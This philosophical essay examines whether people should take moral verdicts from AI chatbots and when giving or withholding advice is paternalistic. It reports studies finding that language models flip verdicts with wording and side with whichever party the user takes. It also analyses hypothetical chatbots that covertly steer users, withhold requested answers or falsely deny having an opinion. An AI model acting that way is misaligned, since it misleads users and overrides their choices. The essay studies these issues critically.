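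How troubling it is to defer to an app's moral judgment depends on what the person defers about. Maya might accept that she should stop buying a brand of chocolate because the app has information about how its suppliers treat their workers. Howell sees little wrong with that, since she is really deferring about facts. He is more troubled if the app works out what follows from values she already holds, as Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would, and more troubled still if she does not know which values it used. The worst case is when the app supplies the value itself, for instance by telling her that grown children owe their parents nothing. A general chatbot can supply the facts, the reasoning and the values in a single reply.

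Howell rejects several explanations of what is wrong with moral deference. One is that moral questions always have higher stakes than others, but whether burping at the table is wrong matters less than whether the rivets in an aircraft's wings will hold. Another is the fear of manipulation, but it would still be odd to adopt a moral belief after reading it from an honest expert's brain with some future scanner. Like Gerald Dworkin, Howell also doubts that deference conflicts with autonomy, because people can freely choose to defer.

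Howell's own explanation concerns character. Generous people believe they should give, want to give, and feel good about giving, and each of these supports the others. A verdict supplies only the belief. Howell compares this to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. Someone can sincerely believe the expert and still not want to hear it. Similarly, someone could learn from Google Morals that they ought to give away much of their wealth and still not want to.

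Howell argues that deference can both reveal a defect of character and cause one. People who have to ask whether suffering is bad must lack the feelings that make this obvious to everyone else. People who take their moral beliefs on trust end up with beliefs that are isolated from each other and from their feelings. They will miss conflicts between those beliefs and may apply them erratically, which makes it hard for other people to trust them.

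The charge that deference reveals a defect fits basic questions much better than dilemmas. Maya asks about the job because she loves her father and also wants a life of her own, and plenty of decent people would hesitate in her place. The charge that deference causes a defect is about what happens to people over time, and Howell supports it with invented characters. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that people who "just see" that something is right may also fail to care about it or to connect it with their other beliefs. She adds that believing a reliable advisor could be a first step towards more coherent moral beliefs.

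### Knowing what is right and understanding why

Hills has a different explanation. She accepts that Maya could gain moral knowledge from a trustworthy advisor, but thinks Maya would still lack moral understanding, which is a grasp of why the verdict is true. Hills defines this understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose the verdict is that Maya should talk to her father before she answers the employer, because he may soon be unable to take part in the decision. If Maya understands this reason, she can follow the explanation when someone gives it and put it in her own words. She can also draw the verdict from the reason, give the reason for the verdict, and do both in similar cases. If the family later thinks of selling her father's house, she will see without prompting that she should ask him soon.

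These last abilities matter most when the advisor is not there, because a bare verdict about the job does not help Maya decide about the house. Other people also care whether she can explain her decision. If her aunt asks why she is leaving, the answer that a chatbot recommended it will not satisfy her. Howell makes the same observation, and adds that we expect people to give their own reasons even when we think those reasons are wrong.

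Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit people deserve for what they do. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper means well, but Hills argues that the action has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper is not responding to the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees. He says that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong may afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, and not because the priest said so. That seems correct, but if this person has no idea what is wrong with lying, they won't know what to do when a lie would protect somebody. So Hills could be mistaken about moral worth and still be right that deferring leaves people without abilities they need.

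Moral character matters as well as understanding. Howell describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but cannot say much about why. He contrasts her with Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions and gets his starting points from Google. Ursula seems the better person, even though Urkel can explain his judgments at length. Researchers who tested chatbot users only on their explanations would therefore give people like Urkel too much credit and people like Ursula too little.

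It also doesn't follow that people should ignore advice in order to understand more. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that moral testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. If Maya refuses to ask anyone, she could end up with neither the right answer nor an understanding of it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that people can gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener work towards it together. A chatbot is well suited to this in one respect, because Maya can ask it "why?" as many times as she likes, though she has to want to know the reasons.

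Hills herself allows children to take moral judgments on trust, along with adults who have good reason to doubt their own judgment. She borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but recognises only blatant cases of it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women he knew when they told him certain men were sexist. Hills says that some people should develop their understanding by using it, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

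### Ordinary moral advice

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that there is nothing especially wrong with taking moral judgments on trust. She thinks philosophers have been misled by strange examples, and offers more familiar ones. A couple asks a friend whether it would be fair to let the richer set of parents pay more towards their wedding. A journalist about to leave for a conflict zone asks whether it would be a lie to evade her family's questions. A girl asks whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. It seems fine for all these people to take a friend's word.

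Sliwa gives two reasons why taking moral judgments on trust is often sensible. The couple would save money if they decided that the larger contribution was fair, so they have grounds to distrust their own judgment. Some people are also better than others at noticing unfairness or cruelty. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at many of them.

Hills distinguishes trusting a verdict from taking advice, where people use what they hear to guide their own thinking. Sliwa replies that perhaps the couple should avoid more thinking. If self-interest has biased them, it may also bias their assessment of the friend's answer, and they could talk themselves out of accepting it.

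Sliwa then explains why the strange cases seem wrong. One man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child at the cost of his new suit. He should have known already, but since he didn't, phoning was a good idea. In another case, Eleanor stops eating meat because a reliable friend says it is wrong. This seems wrong because sensible people disagree about meat, so another reliable friend might have told her the opposite. The owner of a possible Monet has the same problem when experts disagree about the painting, so the problem isn't specific to morality. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame somebody else if things go wrong. In the last case, Maria has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa agrees that this is very troubling, but says it would be just as troubling if Maria deferred to him about food and clothes.

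Sliwa's defence fits Maya's question less well than the wedding. Sensible people disagree about how much of their own lives adults should give up for their parents, so Maya is in much the same position as Eleanor. The defence works better for a narrower question, such as whether an email to her brother is unfair to him. It also works better for one question than for a year of them. If Maya asks every day because she no longer trusts herself to decide, she has started to resemble Maria, even if every answer is good.

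### Deferring to lower the risk of wronging someone

In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) makes the stronger claim that people sometimes have a duty to defer. Enoch argues that people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when all else is equal. If an advisor is more likely to be right than they are, following it lowers that risk.

This is a serious challenge to Howell and Hills, because the person deciding whether to defer is often not the one harmed by a mistake. If Maya insists on judging for herself and gets it wrong, her father may suffer, and any improvement in her character would not help him.

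Suppose Maya faces 100 moral questions with yes-or-no answers. On her own, she would answer 70 correctly, and the advisor would answer 90 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maya right | 63 | 7 |
| Maya wrong | 27 | 3 |

Maya and the advisor disagree about 34 questions, and the advisor is right about 27 of those. By always deferring, Maya would avoid 27 of her own mistakes and take on 7 of the advisor's. Her total would fall from 30 mistakes to 10, and it would fall by the same amount if their mistakes were not independent. Independence does affect how often they are right when they agree. With independent mistakes, that is about 95% of the time, but it would drop to about 88% if the advisor went wrong only where Maya did too.

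The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If each of Maya's 30 mistakes did one unit of harm and each of the advisor's 10 did four, she would do 40 units of harm by deferring and 30 by deciding for herself. Enoch's duty would then not require her to defer, because all else would not be equal.

It also assumes that the 90% applies to the questions Maya asks. People mostly ask for advice about hard questions. Suppose 80 of the 100 are easy and 20 are hard, and the advisor gets 78 of the easy ones right but only 12 of the hard ones. It is still right 90% of the time overall. But if Maya would get 14 of the hard ones right, she should trust herself over the advisor on those.

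The biggest assumption is that she knows how reliable the advisor is. Suppose she thinks it is right either 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. She can expect it to beat her own 70% only if she is more than 50% confident that the higher figure is correct.

### How reliable chatbots are as moral advisors

People usually learn that an advisor is reliable by checking its past answers. The philosopher Julia Driver hinted at a difficulty with this in ethics, which McGrath developed. To check an advisor's moral answers, you already have to know the right ones. Howell thinks people can get around this by testing an advisor on subjects they judge well and then trusting it on others, or by relying on what other people say about it. But an advisor that does well on easy questions may do badly on hard ones, as in the example above.

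Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) are more optimistic in *Artificial moral experts*. They argue that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts, and that laypeople could identify an expert by how often it answers correctly or by how well the people who followed its advice are doing. They suggest consulting more than one expert in case of disagreement, and point out that people can recognise a good argument even if they could not have come up with it. All of this makes sense for human advisors, but it is less helpful for chatbots, because different models often learn from much the same text and may share the same mistakes, and because chatbots are very good at producing text that looks like a good argument.

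In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*.

This finding is evidence of how the advice seemed to readers, but only weak evidence of how often it was right. Readers who could reliably tell correct moral advice from incorrect advice would have much less need of an advisor. Readers may also give high marks to answers that are well written or that agree with what they already thought. Rodríguez-López and Rueda quote Driver's distinction between people who judge well, people who act well and people who are good at moral analysis. A thoughtful reply is evidence that a model is good at analysis, but Maya needs to know whether it judges well.

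Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, and inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If a model gives opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them must be wrong. If rewording the question reverses a model's verdict in a fifth of cases, the model can be right at most 90% of the time across both wordings.

Also in 2025, Vanessa Cheung and two colleagues found that most of the language models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Maya might ask "Should I go?" and be told no, then ask "Should I stay?" and be told no again. Human participants did not show this bias. The same year, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues described moral conflicts to 11 models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side the user had taken. If only one side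 of each conflict was in the right, half of the models' answers in those cases were wrong, so at most 76% of their answers overall could have been right.

That ceiling is still above Maya's imaginary 70%, but only a model that made no other mistakes would reach it. Developers have since released newer models, which may well be more consistent, but a developer may replace a model before Maya has learned how far to trust it. A perfectly consistent model could also be consistently wrong. So Enoch's argument is sound for an advisor that people know to be better than they are, but high ratings do not show that a chatbot is one.

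### Why better advice is not enough

A more reliable advisor would weaken the objection that deferring leads people into error. If it were right 99% of the time and Maya always deferred, she would make one mistake in every 100 judgments instead of 30 in every 100. But she would still be unable to explain the other 99, and she might understand fewer of them than she would with a worse advisor, since she would have less reason to check.

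An excellent advisor would, however, weaken part of the objection from understanding. Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and Maya could ask the advisor about each new case. But she would still need understanding when she cannot ask, because she is in the middle of an argument or has not noticed that there is anything to ask about. She would also need it to give the aunt a reason, and Howell's worry that Maya's feelings will not follow her beliefs would remain.

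In *Moral Deference*, Enoch explains this worry in a way that does not count against deferring. He connects it with the emotions that accompany moral judgments, which people direct at the particular things that are good or bad. Maya is sad that her father will be lonely, not merely that she would be doing "something wrong", which is all a bare verdict tells her. Enoch thinks people feel a similar unease about any moral evidence that does not show them what makes an act right or wrong. So he can say that Maya ought to defer but misses something when she does. Howell can accept that too, since he never claimed that people should not defer. He and Enoch differ more in emphasis than in what they would tell Maya to do about a single hard decision.

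### Authority and inspiration

Maya could perhaps make better judgments and also understand them if she used the advisor differently. Landes and colleagues apply their contrast between deference and inspiration to the design of advisors. Users take the advice of an "authority machine" at face value, but treat the output of an "inspiration machine" as something to think about.

The wording of the advice does not settle whether a machine is an authority machine or an inspiration machine. Most people would hear a verdict in the question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" A flat statement that eating steak is right because it will bring you the most pleasure could prompt people to ask whether pleasure is a good enough reason. A developer therefore cannot turn an authority machine into an inspiration machine just by removing the words "you should". Landes and colleagues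 say that users also have to see the output as worth their effort. Sonja laughs when Rahij makes his usual joke about her statistics, but if a colleague with training in statistics asked the same question seriously, she would check them.

Landes and colleagues doubt that the Giubilini and Savulescu design would inspire its users. People who have entered their own values may feel that they have already done the moral work, and so accept whatever the system outputs. If it stopped working, they would be no better at moral judgment than before they used it. Landes and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgment. On this argument, people who always defer free-ride on others' efforts and cannot help others notice when an authority is mistaken. That would matter a good deal if millions of people deferred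 to the same model.

Inspiration can lead to more mistakes than deference. Using the earlier numbers, suppose that Maya changes her mind only when she judges for herself that the advisor's reason is good. She does so on 18 of the 27 questions where she is wrong and the advisor is right, but also on 2 of the 7 where she is right and the advisor is wrong, because its bad reasons persuade her. She is then wrong about 14 questions in total, compared with 30 if she never asked and 10 if she always deferred. She would understand far more of her answers than if she always deferred, but she would make four more mistakes, and more still if she were worse at telling good reasons from bad ones. Whether the understanding is worth the extra mistakes depends on who would suffer from them, and on whether it helps her to make fewer mistakes later.

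### What this view predicts

Hills and Howell write mostly about what is good, but one can draw a prediction from their work. If users take verdicts on trust, the verdicts will change their minds about equally whether the accompanying reasons are strong, weak or missing, and the users will be unable to explain the judgments or extend them to new cases.

Researchers could test this by giving people the same verdict with a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. Experimenters have already varied the reasons in roughly this way. If good reasons change many more minds than bad ones, people are responding to the reasons and not just deferring. In a second test, held later and without the advisor, researchers could ask people to explain the verdict in their own words and then judge two new cases, one where the same reason applies and one that looks similar but where it does not. The prediction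 fails if people who accepted a bare verdict do as well on this second test as people who worked out the answer or understood the reasons for it.

The new cases would be more informative than the explanations, because people can easily make up a plausible reason for something they already believe. Researchers would also need to test people before showing them the advice, to tell whether they had lost an ability or only missed a chance to understand.

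## When advice, or withholding it, is paternalistic

Maya asked her chatbot whether she should go. She might understand more if it asked her questions instead of giving its verdict. But an advisor that withholds its verdict because working out the answer herself would do her good treats her much as a parent treats a child who wants help with homework. Philosophers call this paternalism. They disagree about how to define it and what is wrong with it, and these disagreements matter for both giving verdicts and withholding them.

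### Three conditions

The first of Gerald Dworkin's two definitions of paternalism, in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, was roughly interfering with people's liberty of action for reasons that concern only their own good. His examples were mostly laws, such as those requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets or forbidding swimming when no lifeguard is on duty. A chatbot has no such power over Maya, so by this definition it could hardly be paternalistic.

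His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, covers more. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by omitting to do it, if

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does this without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

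Dworkin finds interference the hardest of these to define. Threats and lies clearly count, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to have. But he also describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves it to another child with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with that child's liberty or, on most accounts, autonomy. Maya may be in a similar position. Doctors who hide a diagnosis withhold something their patients have a right to know, but it is not obvious that Maya has a right to a chatbot's opinion about her duties.

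*Internal and External Paternalism* makes this condition easier to meet by counting interference with a person's decision-making as well as with their liberty. On that reading, withholding the opinion meets the condition if it disrupts how Maya decides, even if she has no right to the opinion.

An action can meet the consent condition even when nobody objects to it, because people who don't know what somebody is doing to them haven't consented. Users of a chatbot see its replies but rarely see the instructions and training that shaped them.

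The motive condition excludes many refusals. A developer may train a chatbot to avoid verdicts for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, or to protect people like Maya's father. Users might reasonably complain, but the developer is not acting for their good, so it is not treating them paternalistically in Dworkin's sense. If the chatbot has no beliefs, the relevant beliefs are those of the people who decided how it should reply. These people can be paternalistic without realising it, and Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism to cruelty in this respect. Developers also tend to have several motives, and Dworkin wonders whether a condition of this kind is too strict.

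### Soft and hard, means and ends

Mill imagined a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to shout a warning. He thought a bystander could seize the person without really infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, the person speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold the person back only to find out whether they know the bridge is unsafe and are acting voluntarily. If so, the soft paternalist would let them cross, even if they mean to die. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop them anyway.

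Joel Feinberg developed the soft position in the 1980s. According to *Recent Work on: Paternalism* (Begon, 2016), Feinberg thought a choice less than fully voluntary if the person making it was coerced, ignorant of the facts, emotionally disturbed, reasoning mistakenly or not thinking carefully. Few choices pass all of these tests. If Maya writes at two in the morning, upset and having thought about little except the salary, a soft paternalist could find at least two grounds for stepping in. Some critics therefore complain that soft paternalism allows too much interference. One critic, Richard Arneson, points out that some people have a settled preference for deciding on impulse, so an advisor that always slowed them down would go against their own values. Other critics complain that soft paternalism allows too little interference, because it lets people harm themselves as much as they like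 if their choices are voluntary enough.

Paternalists also differ over what they may correct. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. Strong paternalists interfere with the ends too. If a man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may restrain him.

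Suppose Maya wants above all to see her father every month, and has not noticed that the contract allows her only two trips home a year. An advisor that insisted on telling her this before she accepted would be correcting her means. It would be correcting her ends if it pushed her to stay because daughters ought to care more about family than careers. Means and ends are hard to separate in moral advice, because Maya is partly asking what her ends should be.

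The good in question can also be moral. Dworkin distinguishes between interfering to improve people's character because this makes their lives go better and interfering simply to make them better people. Someone who withholds a verdict to improve Maya's moral judgment might have either aim.

### Replacing another person's judgment

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a different account in 2000. On her view, A acts paternalistically towards B when A assumes that A's judgment is better than B's and substitutes it for B's on matters legitimately within B's control, including B's own interests. A can do this without restricting B's liberty or violating any right. Suppose B asks for help building some shelves, and A refuses because A thinks it would be good for B to learn carpentry and does not trust B to learn without a push. Shiffrin calls this paternalistic, though it would not have been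 if A had given B these reasons and persuaded him to build the shelves himself.

The shelves example resembles a chatbot answering "Should I go?" with a question because Maya would benefit from working it out. Shiffrin thinks even giving someone more options can be paternalistic. For example, if Maya said she was overwhelmed and wanted one recommendation, it could be paternalistic for the chatbot to give her six possibilities because choosing builds character.

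Unlike Dworkin, Shiffrin does not require the paternalist to act for the other person's good. In one of her cases, a park ranger stops a climber from making a dangerous ascent because an accident would leave the climber's spouse heartbroken. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that, for her father's sake, steered Maya towards staying could be paternalistic towards her. Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of such cases. Jonathan Quong agrees with Shiffrin that paternalists judge someone's abilities negatively, but he requires them to be trying to benefit that person. He also thinks that giving people facts they blamelessly lacked involves no such judgment, so the warning about Maya's contract would not insult her.

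Cholbi distinguishes three abilities that a paternalist might take over: recognising an option as worth considering, choosing between options, and carrying out the choice. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult child not to drink. She might try to keep the child from ever learning what people see in alcohol, lie about how dangerous it is, or, if the child had already decided not to drink, conceal an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks concealing the invitation is the least objectionable because it leaves the child's decision in place, while the lie interferes with the decision itself.

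On this view, leaving something out can be serious. If a chatbot never mentioned that Maya could ask to start the job six months later, it would keep that option from her altogether, and she would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### When reasons are paternalistic too

Shiffrin's carpenter avoids paternalism by offering reasons, which suggests that a chatbot could do the same. But the philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that offering reasons can itself be paternalistic, if someone does it out of distrust in another person's ability to recognise or weigh them and in a way that intrudes on that person's own thinking. Cholbi agrees, and gives the example of someone who floods another person with reasons while subtly pressing for a quick decision.

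Chatbots can produce many reasons quickly. If Maya mentions the job offer and immediately gets nine reasons to stay, all of them true, she may never find out what she would have thought of on her own. Timing matters as much as content, since the same nine reasons might help her a week later, after she had made her own list.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be objectionable, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. That makes the problem easier to avoid, because an advisor can ask Maya whether she wants its reasons now.

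Withholding reasons can also be insulting. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) describes David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation. He meets a pregnant waitress, Rebecca, who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has his arguments ready but decides that she is incapable of engaging with them, so he says nothing. Galley argues that this is paternalistic because David distrusts Rebecca's ability to respond to reasons and relies on his own judgment of her competence. In Galley's view, David should have assumed that she had made an error, as rational people do, and offered her the evidence.

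Galley's argument poses a problem for any designer who makes an advisor withhold its arguments for fear that users will simply adopt them. Such a designer would be treating Maya as David treats Rebecca, although the designer expects Maya to agree too readily, while David expects Rebecca not to listen. Galley thinks the advisor should offer its reasons and leave room for Maya to argue back. He says persuaders have an "authoritative air" when they expect people to see the point but will not let them dispute it.

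Philosophers discuss similar cases as epistemic paternalism, which Bondy (2024) defines roughly as interfering in other people's inquiry for their own sake, to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with the example of courts that keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended some interference of this kind, partly because people tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves and so don't correct their own. Bondy argues that if persuading people with reasons is ever paternalistic, it is epistemic paternalism.

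An advisor that withholds its verdict so that Maya will understand the question better is acting like a court that controls what jurors hear. But jurors decide somebody else's fate, and the defendant's strong claim to a fair verdict gives the court a reason for this control that has nothing to do with the jurors' own good. Maya's father also has an interest in what she decides, but she is mainly deciding about her own life, and no court has given her advisor the job of controlling her evidence.

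### Paternalism that respects autonomy

Some interference seems compatible with respect for a person's autonomy, or even required by it. Dworkin's example is Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him. They could rightly refuse when he begged to be freed, since that was the change of mind he had wanted to guard against. Cholbi thinks interference isn't paternalistic at all when the person has consented to it in this way, even if it involves force, as when psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment during a later crisis.

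Maya could make a similar arrangement. One calm Sunday, she might tell the chatbot to respond only with questions when she asks about her family, even if she begs for an answer. If she is tired on Tuesday night and begs, the chatbot can refuse, because she foresaw this. But if her father has a fall on Wednesday and she has to decide by noon whether to fly home, she may have a good reason to cancel the arrangement, one she could not have foreseen on Sunday. Ulysses only had to get past one island, so his men knew when to untie him. An instruction with no end date would give Maya's past self too much power over her later self.

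Correcting ignorance is easier to justify. Dworkin considers three smokers. One does not know the risks and needs education or a warning. Another knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so preventing them from smoking would serve their own goal. The third knows the figures but discounts them because the illness is far off. Dworkin thinks some interference might be justified there too, since this smoker would stop if they weighed the danger accurately. That goes further than providing information, because someone else has to decide which weighing is accurate.

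Interference may also preserve people's ability to choose later. Mill thought the law should not enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Dworkin extends this idea to drugs that destroy the capacity for reasoned choice. He thinks people would most readily accept paternalism where it "preserves and enhances" their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

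This could justify withholding verdicts if they gradually weaken people's judgment. But unlike a slave, who cannot choose to leave, Maya can take one verdict about a job and never ask for another. The argument needs evidence that the damage is serious and hard to reverse, and even then it would apply better to someone who has asked for verdicts every day for a year than to someone who asks once.

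### What a rational person would agree to

Most people have made no arrangement like Ulysses's. For them, Dworkin suggested asking what fully rational people would accept. People know that they are sometimes irrational, weak-willed or ignorant, so it would be prudent to take out what he calls "social insurance policies". He thinks fully rational people would accept some protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and against decisions made under extreme pressure.

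One of his suggestions, which he admits is far-fetched, is a board that would have to meet and talk with anyone who intended to commit suicide. The board would include a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval. An advisor that asked Maya a few questions before giving its verdict would do something similar on a much smaller scale, since it would delay her without overruling her.

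Hypothetical consent can justify nearly anything, because defenders of a measure can always reply that the people who object would accept it if they were more rational. Gerald Dworkin himself calls it a "more-or-less blank check". He makes a similar argument about drivers who know the risks but think fastening a seat belt is too much bother. He thinks they weigh the inconvenience irrationally and would admit it after a serious accident. This is plausible for seat belts, but a designer could just as easily claim that a fully rational Maya would give her career less weight, and sensible people disagree about that. Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection in the 1970s, in a discussion of John Rawls. He argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, so Maya is not bound by what an imaginary, wiser Maya would have agreed to.

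Gerald Dworkin replied to the first worry by setting two limits on interference. Whoever wants to interfere must carry a heavy burden of proof about what the harm is and how likely it is. They must also use an alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, if one exists, even at great expense or inconvenience. Defenders of hypothetical consent could also tie it to what the actual person values, as weak paternalists do, rather than to what an ideal person would value. Ronald Dworkin's objection is harder to answer, but one can say that what people would reasonably agree to still shows whether a measure treats them fairly, even if it does not bind them.

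For AI advisors, Gerald Dworkin's second limit is more important than his first. A legislature has to guess what drivers would accept about seat belts because it cannot ask them all, but a chatbot can ask Maya in one sentence whether she would like questions or an answer. It therefore has little excuse for relying on hypothetical consent, except in emergencies when the person may be unable to give actual consent.

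### Four replies to Maya

Suppose the chatbot could treat Maya in four ways, and in each case its developer wants only what is good for her. All four then meet the motive condition, so whether each is paternalistic depends on whether it involves interference and whether Maya consents.

Maya asks "Should I go?" and the chatbot says she should stay for another year. The verdict may be wrong, and a habit of taking verdicts may weaken her judgment, but the chatbot has not acted paternalistically, because she asked for its verdict. If it instead gave whichever answer was most likely to calm her down, it would resemble a doctor who prescribes a placebo. She might feel better, but she would be basing her decision on something false, which she never agreed to.

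*Maya gets a verdict she did not ask for.* She asks about work permits, and the chatbot explains them and then adds that she should not leave her father. She did not consent to the remark, but she can ignore it. Dworkin says the warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and one unwanted sentence seems no worse. It would be different if the chatbot refused to explain the permits until she talked about her father.

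Even a remark that does not meet Dworkin's definition can be insulting. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that interference from a friend or partner can be acceptable when the same interference from a stranger would be wrong, because friends and partners share a history and projects, know and trust each other, and are vulnerable to each other. Maya's aunt might therefore be entitled to say "You can't leave him now." A chatbot that remembers a year of conversations has some knowledge of Maya, but she has no comparable knowledge of it, and it has not made itself vulnerable to her.

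*It steers her in a way she cannot see.* Maya asks for a balanced list of considerations. The developer has told the chatbot to favour keeping families together, so it describes staying as "being there for him" and puts the possibility of long visits last. Everything on the list is true. Doctors can influence patients in the same way, because patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

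Maya has not consented to this, because she does not know about it. Dworkin describes a test for whether a hidden influence limits people's autonomy. It does if they would reject the influence on discovering it, and it would then stop working. If Maya would be annoyed to learn about the instruction, and would read the list quite differently, the steering meets all three conditions for paternalism. If the developer were steering her for its own profit instead, it would be manipulating her, but not paternalistically.

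Some influence is unavoidable, because something has to come first on the list. In a much-discussed example, a cafeteria manager likewise has to put something at eye level, whether fruit or cake. But everyone in the cafeteria sees the same shelf. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, warns that an AI assistant could learn from each user's past behaviour and keep adjusting how it presents their options, through algorithms that nobody can easily inspect. Maya and her aunt might compare their lists and find that the chatbot had led them in different directions, but people rarely compare private conversations.

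*The chatbot asks questions instead of giving Maya the verdict she asked for.* It asks what she would regret more. She replies that she has thought about this for three weeks and just wants to know what it thinks. It then asks what her father would say.

Here the chatbot acts against Maya's express wishes, so the consent condition holds. Whether it interferes with her autonomy is less clear. The case of the father's bequest suggests that it does not, because Maya may have no claim to the verdict and could get one from her aunt or another chatbot within a minute. But Cholbi regards withholding information from people for their own benefit as the simplest example of paternalism by omission, because it is meant to regulate how they deliberate. The chatbot lets Maya decide about the job but overrules her choice of how to decide. On Gerald Dworkin's account, people can autonomously choose to live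 as a priest directs, so they can presumably also choose to hear one opinion about a job.

So questions can meet Dworkin's definition if interfering with how Maya decides counts as interfering with her autonomy. The case is clearer on Shiffrin's account, because it has the same structure as the shelves example. A soft paternalist could defend the first question because it might show whether Maya had thought the matter over. Now that she has said she has, the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to hold her back.

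### Consent and a way out

The developer can keep the questions and still avoid paternalism. Maya could choose a questioning advisor at the outset, after it told her that it would not give verdicts. Accepting several pages of terms would not be enough, because she would not know that she had given up an answer. Or the chatbot could begin with questions, explain that they are meant to help her, and tell her that she can have its view whenever she asks. This is what Shiffrin recommends in the shelves example, where A may try to persuade B to do the work but should not just refuse.

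The way out has to be easy to use. If Maya has to ask four times, answer five more questions, or read a paragraph about the importance of thinking for herself, the chatbot is still making her work for something it could give her at once. It also has to give her its real answer when she asks. "I have no opinion" is a good reply, and not a paternalistic one, if the chatbot's verdicts change with the wording of the question. But it is a lie if the developer knows that the chatbot would give a consistent verdict and has told it to deny this.

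Many users will stay with the questions just because the chatbot starts with them. This makes the questions a nudge, which is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for arranging choices to influence people predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge need not be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option kept its effect even after researchers told people about the default. If the same holds for advice, telling users why the chatbot begins with questions would do little to weaken the nudge.

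### Nudges towards reflection

An advisor that only asks questions can still steer people. Lara rejects nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push users towards a particular moral view, but accepts those that make them stop and think. Supporters of Socratic assistants, which question users instead of giving them verdicts, have suggested nudges of the second kind. The assistant might remind Maya that last month she said the opposite, point out that one of her sources is unreliable, or use a traffic light to show whether she is too tired or hungry to think clearly. These supporters argue that such nudges are not manipulative if they don't serve moral criteria foreign to the user and if the user can notice them in time and resist them easily.

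The traffic light passes these tests as long as it only informs Maya. If the assistant refused to continue until the light turned green, it would impose a cooling-off period she had not agreed to. A reminder that she has contradicted herself is easy to notice, but somebody who hates to appear inconsistent may find it hard to resist, so its supporters concede that such nudges have to suit the individual. They reject outright the idea of phrasing questions so that users subtly become more doubtful. This might well make Maya more reflective, but she would notice the phrasing, if at all, only after it had influenced her.

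It is harder to show that an open nudge towards reflection is neutral. Maya may be certain that she must not leave her father, and she may be right. An assistant that keeps asking whether she is sure treats her certainty as a problem. It also has to choose which contradictions to mention. If it reminds her of every promise she made to her father and none that she made to herself, it is using her own words to steer her towards staying.

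### What this view predicts

If users mind having their judgment overridden without their agreement, they should object less to verdicts they asked for than to refusals they did not agree to or hidden steering they later discover. They should also mind the same questions from an advisor less if they chose to be asked them or could easily get an answer instead.

To test this, researchers could divide people into four groups. The first would ask for a verdict and get one. The second would ask for a balanced list, get one slanted toward the same verdict, and learn about the slant afterwards. The third and fourth would ask for a verdict and get only questions, but the fourth would have agreed to this beforehand. Everyone would then rate how much the advisor had respected them and say whether they stood by their decision.

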